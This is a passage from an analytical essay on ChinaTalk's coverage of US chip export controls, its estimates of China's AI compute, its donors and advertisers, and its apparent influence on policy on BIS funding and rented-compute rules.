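Huang also argues that China can make up for weak chips by using more of them. On Dwarkesh Patel's podcast in April 2026, he said that China makes 60% of the world's "mainstream" chips and asked why it couldn't put four or ten times as many together, given its cheap energy. ChinaTalk's *No Jensen, Not All Compute is Created Equal* shows that the 60% figure is a poor measure of computing power, because those are mostly chips for cars and washing machines, and one Nvidia B200 does about 20,000 times as much arithmetic as a typical one.

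The article's case against massing AI chips is less secure. It argues that weak chips must exchange data more often, over links much slower than their own memory, so each added chip helps less. One reader objected in the ChinaTalk comments that Huawei designs whole systems to get around this. Huawei's CloudMatrix links 384 910C chips and reportedly does about 300 petaflops (300 quadrillion operations per second), though it uses far more chips and power than an Nvidia system would. The article also rates the 910C slightly below the H20 for training, while in ChinaTalk's own count the 910C has five times the H20's arithmetic performance.

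McGuire had already avoided the problem in a reply arguing that Huawei couldn't make enough chips even if it could join them together with no loss.

Paul Triolo, who advises companies on China at the consultancy DGA Albright Stonebridge Group, thinks the controls do the United States more harm than good. In the Sinica Podcast episode *Paul Triolo on Nvidia H200s, Chinese EUV Breakthroughs*, he discussed the H200 decision as the collapse of Biden's chip policy. The episode also covers Chinese progress on advanced lithography, which matters to his case because the controls achieve less if China soon learns to make the tools it can't buy.

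Mueller argues that controls on compute can't work without drawing in more and more of the digital economy. November's remote-access rule fits this description, since it requires data centres in other countries to identify their Chinese users, according to *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (Tang, 2026). *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) cites reports that banks have since put loans for some Southeast Asian data centres on hold.

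Schneider answered that Nvidia, then worth $4 trillion, could do without another $10 billion in sales. Miller pointed out that American AI companies may gain what Nvidia loses, because their Chinese competitors would be weaker. The risk of Chinese retaliation is harder to dismiss. In 2025 China restricted exports of rare-earth magnets, and American car makers warned that they would have to close plants. McGuire blamed Trump's tariffs for this and thought Washington could have hit back harder. Neither side has estimated the total costs or gains.

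### Where Schneider is less hawkish

Several readers object to the premise. In the ChinaTalk comments under the H200 episode, one called it "obscenely irresponsible" to make harm to China's economy an American goal, and asked why, if competition is so damaging, the United States sells chips to Japan and Europe. Someone who appears to be Schneider replied that those are treaty allies, pointed to China's growing nuclear arsenal, and said he was less keen than Alperovitch on slowing China's growth. In the episode, though, Schneider had said that strengthening Chinese competitors would harm American industry for decades.

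He has been more consistent about renting chips to Chinese companies. In 2025 he suggested letting Amazon sell them access to Nvidia chips in Malaysia, where the United States could monitor their use and cut off access in a war. Heim made the same case for renting over selling. Schneider was also open to trading chips for security concessions, such as an end to Chinese harassment of the Philippines. ChinaTalk has even published a case for buying Chinese memory chips.

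Renting compute looked less attractive once ChinaTalk tried to measure it. Rented compute turned out to be the largest part of ChinaTalk's estimate of China's compute, and much of it goes through little-known companies that Washington can't easily monitor.

### Counting the chips

ChinaTalk published two estimates of China's compute on consecutive days in April 2026. For the first half of *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, Aqib Zakaria added up the chips in H100-equivalents (H100e). A chip's H100e value is its peak operations per second divided by the H100's.

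| Source of compute | Central estimate (H100e) | 90% range (H100e) |
|---|---|---|
| Bought legally from abroad | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 |
| Smuggled | 452,000 | 193,500–1,345,000 |
| Made in China | 904,000 | 560,000–1,100,000 |
| Rented overseas | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1,800,000 |
| Total | about 2.8 million | 1.8–4.8 million |

The figures for legal purchases are the most reliable because the sellers are public companies that report their sales. Huawei accounts for most of the Chinese total, with 600,000 Ascend 910Bs and 650,000 910Cs since early 2024, or about 700,000 H100e. Those numbers are hard to reconcile with the 200,000 chips a year that Schneider's guests had relied on in 2025. The stock of parts that Huawei obtained from TSMC before controls tightened may partly explain the difference. Zakaria warns that nobody outside China has properly tested whether the chips perform as advertised.

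For smuggling in 2024, Zakaria used a median estimate of 140,000 chips from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. For 2025, he ran a simulation that picked a random value from a plausible range for each unknown, added the values up, and repeated this 200,000 times. The median total was 240,000 H100e. After prosecutors accused Supermicro executives of plotting to sell $2.6 billion worth of Nvidia chips to China, Zakaria raised his assumptions, which increased the median by 30% to 312,000.

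Other estimates of smuggled compute are higher. The research group Epoch AI, which supplied much of Zakaria's other data, puts it at 660,000 H100e. That is nearly 50% above his figure but well within his range, and would raise the total only to about 3 million. Nanos and colleagues say that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts have ended up in China, enough power for roughly a million H100s, but their figure also covers most of 2026. Grunewald's "almost half" for the combined share of smuggled and rented chips is close to ChinaTalk's 52%.

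Rented overseas compute is the least certain category. Zakaria started with known projects, chiefly a cluster ByteDance uses in Johor, Malaysia, and scaled up the total to allow for unknown ones. He asked the four largest American cloud companies how much of their compute serves Chinese customers, and none would tell him. He doubted that Chinese labs could use these chips for large training runs, because sending data over such a distance causes delays. A reader replied that distance hardly matters for training and that China's limits on exporting data are the more likely obstacle. The reader is probably right, since in December Schneider had cited a *Financial Times* report of Chinese companies training models in Malaysia and Singapore.

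Apart from rounding, the low end of the total's range is the sum of the four low ends, and the high end is the sum of the four high ends. The total would reach either limit only if all four estimates were badly wrong in the same direction. If the errors are independent and the separate ranges are sound, the true 90% range for the total is narrower.

Even on the central estimate, America's lead looks smaller than Schneider had suggested. In December he cited a chart from the Institute for Progress, another think tank, that put the compute of the United States and its allies at 13 times China's. Zakaria compares his total for China with Epoch AI's estimate of 20 million H100e worldwide, which leaves the rest of the world with about six times as much as China. Without the rented chips, the ratio is about ten to one.

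### Working back from demand

In the second half of ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, Nick Corvino tried to reach the same number by estimating how much work China's AI systems do, then how many chips that work would require.

Corvino began with inference, which he thinks keeps 237,000 H100 equivalents (H100e) running constantly. The largest part, about 50,000, serves businesses, a figure he got by assuming that Chinese companies use 40% as much AI as American ones. Some 300 million casual users, who send a few short queries a day, need only about 1,000 H100e in total. He assumed that installed inference chips are busy 55% of the time, so China would need about 431,000 H100e for inference.

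For training, he took the 2.788 million chip-hours that DeepSeek reported for its V3 model and added half for likely underreporting. Scaling this up to the other labs, with their failed runs and experiments, gave 298 million H100e-hours a year. A training chip that runs for four months a year at 80% use supplies 2,336 hours, which implies 128,000 chips. Finally, he assumed that only 20% of the chips China has ever bought are doing anything at a given moment. The rest are in transit, in reserve or waiting for someone to install them. The whole calculation is:

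(237,000 ÷ 0.55 + 128,000) ÷ 0.20 ≈ 2.8 million H100e

Zakaria and Corvino say they compared notes only after finishing, and ChinaTalk took their agreement as a sign that they were on the right track. The agreement is weak evidence, because Corvino's method allows a wide range of results. His workloads account for about 560,000 chips, which he divides by 20% to get about 2.8 million. He considers anything from 10% to 30% plausible, based on conversations and common estimates, and that range gives totals from 5.6 million down to 1.9 million. Almost any result Zakaria was likely to get would have fallen within it. Corvino himself allows that both may be wrong "in ways that happen to equalize".

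The last step also seems to count idle chips twice. Corvino defines the 20% as the share of chips in use at a given moment, but the 560,000 already includes inference chips idle between requests and training chips idle between runs. By his own figures, about 237,000 H100e are in use for inference and, averaged over the year, 34,000 for training. Dividing their sum by 0.20 gives just under 1.4 million, about half the published figure. He is also estimating the chips China has bought, while more than a third of Zakaria's total is rented.

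A reader of Zakaria's article suggested a check that may be better. According to a speech on a Chinese government website, China had 1.59 million petaflops of AI compute at the end of 2025. If that figure refers to 16-bit arithmetic, as Chinese official figures usually do, it equals about 1.6 million H100e, close to the 1.8 million that Zakaria counts inside China. If it refers to 8-bit arithmetic, the basis of ChinaTalk's unit, it equals only about 800,000 H100e.

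### What the unit leaves out

The H20 shows the problem with counting in H100e, which measures only arithmetic performance. China bought about 1.5 million H20s, more than any other chip in the count, but they add only 224,000 H100e. Measured by memory bandwidth, they would equal about 1.8 million H100s. Zakaria acknowledges that the H20 may be better than the H100 at inference.

The unit also understates the speed of Nvidia's newest chips, because it rates every chip at eight bits and these run roughly twice as fast with four-bit numbers. ChinaTalk's reply to Huang uses this to argue that a country with a few excellent chips can be well ahead of one with the same H100e total in weaker chips. That is true for training the most advanced models. For running finished models, the count of 2.8 million H100e probably understates China's useful compute because of its H20s.

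## Money, think-tank ties and influence on policy

ChinaTalk published estimates of how much compute China has, hoping they would "inform policy". Subscriptions, advertising and grants pay for such work. ChinaTalk names donors and advertisers on its website but does not give amounts.

The most detailed figures come from mid-2023, when Schneider applied for money on Manifund, a website where donors choose projects to support. In the application, *Support for deep coverage of China and AI*, he wrote that he had been running the newsletter and podcast on $35,000 a year from subscriptions and the occasional ad, and living mainly on consulting work. He asked for $150,000 so that he could stop consulting and hire a researcher, at $85,000, to work only on China and AI safety. Joel Becker, who had money to give away on the site, offered $10,000 and later another $5,000. Becker admired the podcast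 but found the proposal unfocused, and thought Schneider was trying to find out which project donors would most easily fund.

### Donors and advertisers

ChinaTalk has named its donors at three points since then, and the lists differ.

| Donor | What it is | When ChinaTalk named it |
|---|---|---|
| Andrew Marshall Foundation | Supports work on long-term military strategy | End of 2023; 2026 |
| Manifund | Funding website | End of 2023 |
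| Emergent Ventures | Grant programme run by the economist Tyler Cowen | January 2025; 2026 |
| Schmidt Futures | Philanthropy of Eric Schmidt, former head of Google | January 2025 |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | Fund for AI-safety projects | January 2025 |
| Evan Hubinger | Safety researcher at Anthropic | January 2025 |
| Coefficient Giving | Large grantmaker, formerly Open Philanthropy | 2026 |
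| Macroscopic Ventures | Funder concerned with AI risk | 2026 |
| CSIS | Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank | 2026 |
| Anthropic | Developer of the Claude models | 2026 |
| US-Japan Foundation | Supports ties between the two countries | 2026 |

The current list on the ChinaTalk website omits four earlier donors and describes all the grants as past, without giving dates. Emergent Atlas, an unofficial guide to Emergent Ventures, dates that program's grant to March 2019, when Schneider's subject was the rise of Chinese technology in general.

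Past advertisers include two AI companies, Cognition and ElevenLabs, and the mobile carrier Cape. Two others, Accenture Federal Services, which sells consulting to US agencies, and the Innovation Alliance, which lobbies for stronger patents, have reason to want to reach officials. Schneider tells prospective advertisers that his readers "quite literally write the policies" on China. He also offers to produce sponsored content and paid interviews with advertisers.

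Schneider's rule that he takes only unrestricted money applies to grants, so it doesn't cover an interview a company paid for. ChinaTalk also published an article funded by the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, which is harder to reconcile with the rule. Tarbell gives $1,000 to $20,000 for particular pieces of reporting, according to a notice from CASW, an association for science writing, and AI in China is one of Tarbell's chosen subjects. Freelancers can apply, so the money may have gone directly to the writer. Even then, a donor's choice of subject helped decide what ChinaTalk published. Tarbell also listed ChinaTalk among the newsrooms taking its reporting fellows in 2025.

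The 2023 application was also for a defined project, with a list of topics and a dedicated post. Schneider may have adopted the rule later, or he may apply it only to donors' demands and not to his own proposals.

### Chip controls and the AI-safety donors

Anthropic has argued publicly for tight export controls on chips, and it stands to gain from them because they hold back competing Chinese labs. Many people in AI safety favour the controls for other reasons, and the donors overlap. Dustin Moskovitz, whose fortune supports Coefficient Giving, and Eric Schmidt invested in Anthropic's first funding round in 2021. Coefficient Giving and the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund have also backed Tarbell, according to Civic Tech Field Guide's *Tarbell Center for AI Journalism*. A reader could fairly ask whether ChinaTalk supports chip controls because its donors do.

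AI-safety funding probably didn't prompt Schneider's support for stricter chip controls. In July 2023, *How to Enforce The Chip Ban* (Schneider, Fist and Heim, 2023) called for stricter enforcement. Around that time, ChinaTalk had no outside funding, according to the Manifund application. Schneider was already looking for AI-safety money, so he may have had such donors in mind, but they weren't yet paying him.

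His position had hardened by December 2024, after the grants began. Welch and Schneider (2024), in *Biden’s Final Export Control Salvo Misfires*, called the October 2022 rules "excellent" and gave the latest ones a C+. Schneider argued for the controls in four steps, citing strategic competition with China and the chance of a lasting lead in hardware, but not AI safety. Dylan Patel, a guest on the episode, gave him fresh evidence that the existing rules leaked, saying that China's share of sales at the big makers of chip tools had risen from about 30% to the high 40s since the rules came in.

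In 2023 ChinaTalk promised in-depth coverage of Chinese debates about AI safety, the donors' own cause, but it publishes little on how labs test or control their models. If the donors were steering the coverage, one would expect more of it to be about safety.

ChinaTalk does less well on disclosure. In June 2026 the government forced Anthropic to take its Claude Fable 5 model offline by restricting foreign access to it, and ChinaTalk recorded an emergency episode about the decision. Schneider and his guest, Chris McGuire, said the security problem might be real but called the government's handling of it chaotic. Neither the written introduction nor the first part of the conversation mentions that Anthropic has funded ChinaTalk. The grant may have come after June, but ChinaTalk gives no date for it, so readers can't check. One episode also isn't enough to judge ChinaTalk's usual practice.

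### Ties to other institutions

Schneider is an adjunct fellow in the technology and national security programme at the think tank CNAS. Adjunct fellows are outside affiliates who usually work elsewhere. His CNAS profile lists some of his articles and podcasts, including a ChinaTalk episode with Tim Fist on building compute in America. Fist was at CNAS when he co-wrote the 2023 article. ChinaTalk took its estimate of how many chips were smuggled in 2024 from CNAS. But the two are separate organisations, and CNAS isn't on any of the donor lists.

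In 2023, ChinaTalk was legally just Schneider's own business, and he planned to work with the Foreign Policy Research Institute, where he also has a profile, to receive charitable money. Lawfare was carrying the podcast by October 2022, when Schneider interviewed the export lawyer Kevin Wolf about the first big chip rules in *EMERGENCY PODCAST* (Schneider, 2022). CSIS has been a donor, and Gregory Allen, who works on AI policy there, has been a guest.

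### Signs of influence

ChinaTalk's own claims are the weakest evidence of its influence on policy. In January 2025 it said that senior White House officials, senators and Cabinet secretaries had praised its work, but it named none of them. Schneider told donors in 2023 that he regularly briefed senior officials, and he offered to show the donors a private list.

ChinaTalk quotes Peter Harrell, a former senior director on Biden's National Security Council, as saying that the show explained complicated issues in a way senior policymakers could understand. He has since become a regular on one of Schneider's panels. Mike Gallagher, then chair of the House Select Committee on China, and Kurt Campbell, who then ran Asia policy at the White House, came on the podcast in 2023. Schneider called them longtime listeners. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, came on after leaving office.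 These interviews show that senior people consider ChinaTalk worth their time, though officials also give interviews to spread their own views.

Other institutions have republished ChinaTalk's work. RAND republished *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025), which argued that America's advantage lay in its total compute rather than in having the best single model. Its author, Lennart Heim, worked at RAND. The venture capital firm a16z had no such tie to *H20s to China + 15% with Chris Miller and Lennart Heim* (Miller, Heim and Schneider, 2025), but shared it with an audience of investors through its podcast. In July 2026 Schneider was the guest expert on a Council on Foreign Relations podcast about compute and the rivalry with China.

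Other analysts also use ChinaTalk's numbers. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, from May 2026, estimated that China rents between 670,000 and 9 million H100e, with the low end more likely. It compared that estimate with ChinaTalk's figure of about a million, one of the few single numbers available to officials.

### More money for BIS

ChinaTalk made its case for a bigger BIS budget in the 2023 article. Schneider and colleagues reported that BIS had only two export enforcement staff in China, and that its analysts couldn't use American trade data to see where controlled goods were going because the systems classified products differently. They asked Congress to increase BIS's overall funding and to pay for a new programme, which they thought would cost less than $5 million a year.

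Under that programme, sellers would register each controlled chip by a unique number and report any resale or loss. BIS would then pick chips at random and check that the registered owner still had them. The authors estimated that 5,000 inspections a year would give more than 90% confidence that nobody was smuggling enough chips for a supercomputer. The arithmetic is sound for plausible numbers. If 1,000 out of two million chips had gone to China, a random sample of 5,000 would have a 92% chance of including at least one of them:

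1 − (1 − 1,000 ÷ 2,000,000)^5,000 ≈ 0.92

BIS's budget rose by about a fifth, from just under $200 million when CSIS published *Mismatch of Strategy and Budgets in AI Chip Export Controls* to $235 million in fiscal 2026, according to Mondaq's *BIS Seeks Significant Funding Increase for FY 2027*. The Trump administration had asked for $303 million, according to Axios' *BIS head defends budget hike request* (2025). BIS wanted $106 million and 226 posts from that request to expand enforcement (BIS, 2025). For fiscal 2027 it has asked for $450 million and 1,077 more posts, some of which may be used for tariff work.

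ChinaTalk joined the campaign for a larger BIS budget late and played a minor part in it. CSIS had called for an increase in December 2022, in a report that Axios (2022) covered, and Schneider and colleagues cited CSIS for the cost of modernising BIS's systems. In May 2023 Kevin Wolf told a House subcommittee that BIS needed at least twice its budget, and several members agreed, according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Needs More Resources, 'Culture Shift,' House Subcommittee Hears* (2023). By December 2023 the Commerce Secretary, Gina Raimondo, was making the same complaint in public, The Washington Times (2023) reported.

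When the White House backed an increase in BIS funding in 2025, John Moolenaar, Gallagher's successor as committee chair, pointed to the committee's own investigation of DeepSeek in *Moolenaar Backs BIS Funding Boost, Demands Tougher Tools to Block CCP Threats* (2025). If the government adopted the random inspections, that would be a better sign of ChinaTalk's influence, because far fewer people were proposing them. The closest item in the 2027 request is 40 more officers abroad to check how buyers use American technology, but BIS could have asked for them without the article's influence.

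### The rule on rented compute

In 2023, Schneider and colleagues opposed a blanket ban on renting American cloud computing to Chinese customers. They expected those customers to turn to foreign providers, which Washington could not easily control. They wanted cloud companies to check who their customers were, as banks do, with the strictest checks for anyone using thousands of export-controlled chips at once. If Chinese cloud companies with data centres abroad wouldn't cooperate, they suggested, the United States could put conditions on its chip exports to prevent those companies from offering the chips for rent.

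The rule BIS released in November 2026 uses the same method but applies it well beyond data centres that Chinese cloud companies run. As Morrison Foerster explain, it also requires licences to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for many American companies.

According to IST's *A Changing Export Control Landscape*, Congress was discussing limits on remote access in January 2026, three months before ChinaTalk estimated how much compute China rents. In May the Carnegie Endowment pointed out that BIS could already restrict foreign cloud services by attaching conditions to chip exports, but had never done so.

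Pressure grew over the summer. Kimi K3, a new Chinese model, showed that Chinese companies could legally use Nvidia's Blackwell chips by renting them, and BIS began a review within days, as The Next Web's *The US is mapping how China rents the Nvidia chips* reported. By then the House had passed a bill on the subject, and the Commerce Department had shelved its own draft rules. In November a scandal over Megaspeed, a company that rents out Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia, led Jensen Huang to resign as Nvidia's chief executive, and the rule followed within days. BIS (2026) said in its announcement that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule.

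ChinaTalk therefore didn't put rented compute on the agenda in 2026, although it may have helped officials see the size of the problem. Schneider introduced his emergency episode on the rule by saying that China rented two-fifths of its compute; ChinaTalk's central estimate is 36%. The episode also raised the worry that Chinese companies would move their business from Malaysia to data centres in Northern Virginia, which the rule doesn't cover. In 2023 Schneider had preferred to have them there, as long as American providers checked their customers.

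Evidence that ChinaTalk contributed would have to come from the people who wrote the rule or the budget. An official might recall using its work, or its figures might appear in the rule's 132 pages, in testimony or in a briefing paper. A draft that changed soon after a ChinaTalk article would be stronger evidence. Schneider's private list of the officials he briefed could show who heard his arguments, but not that they heard them from him first, since Heim, Allen, Wolf and McGuire also have government contacts.
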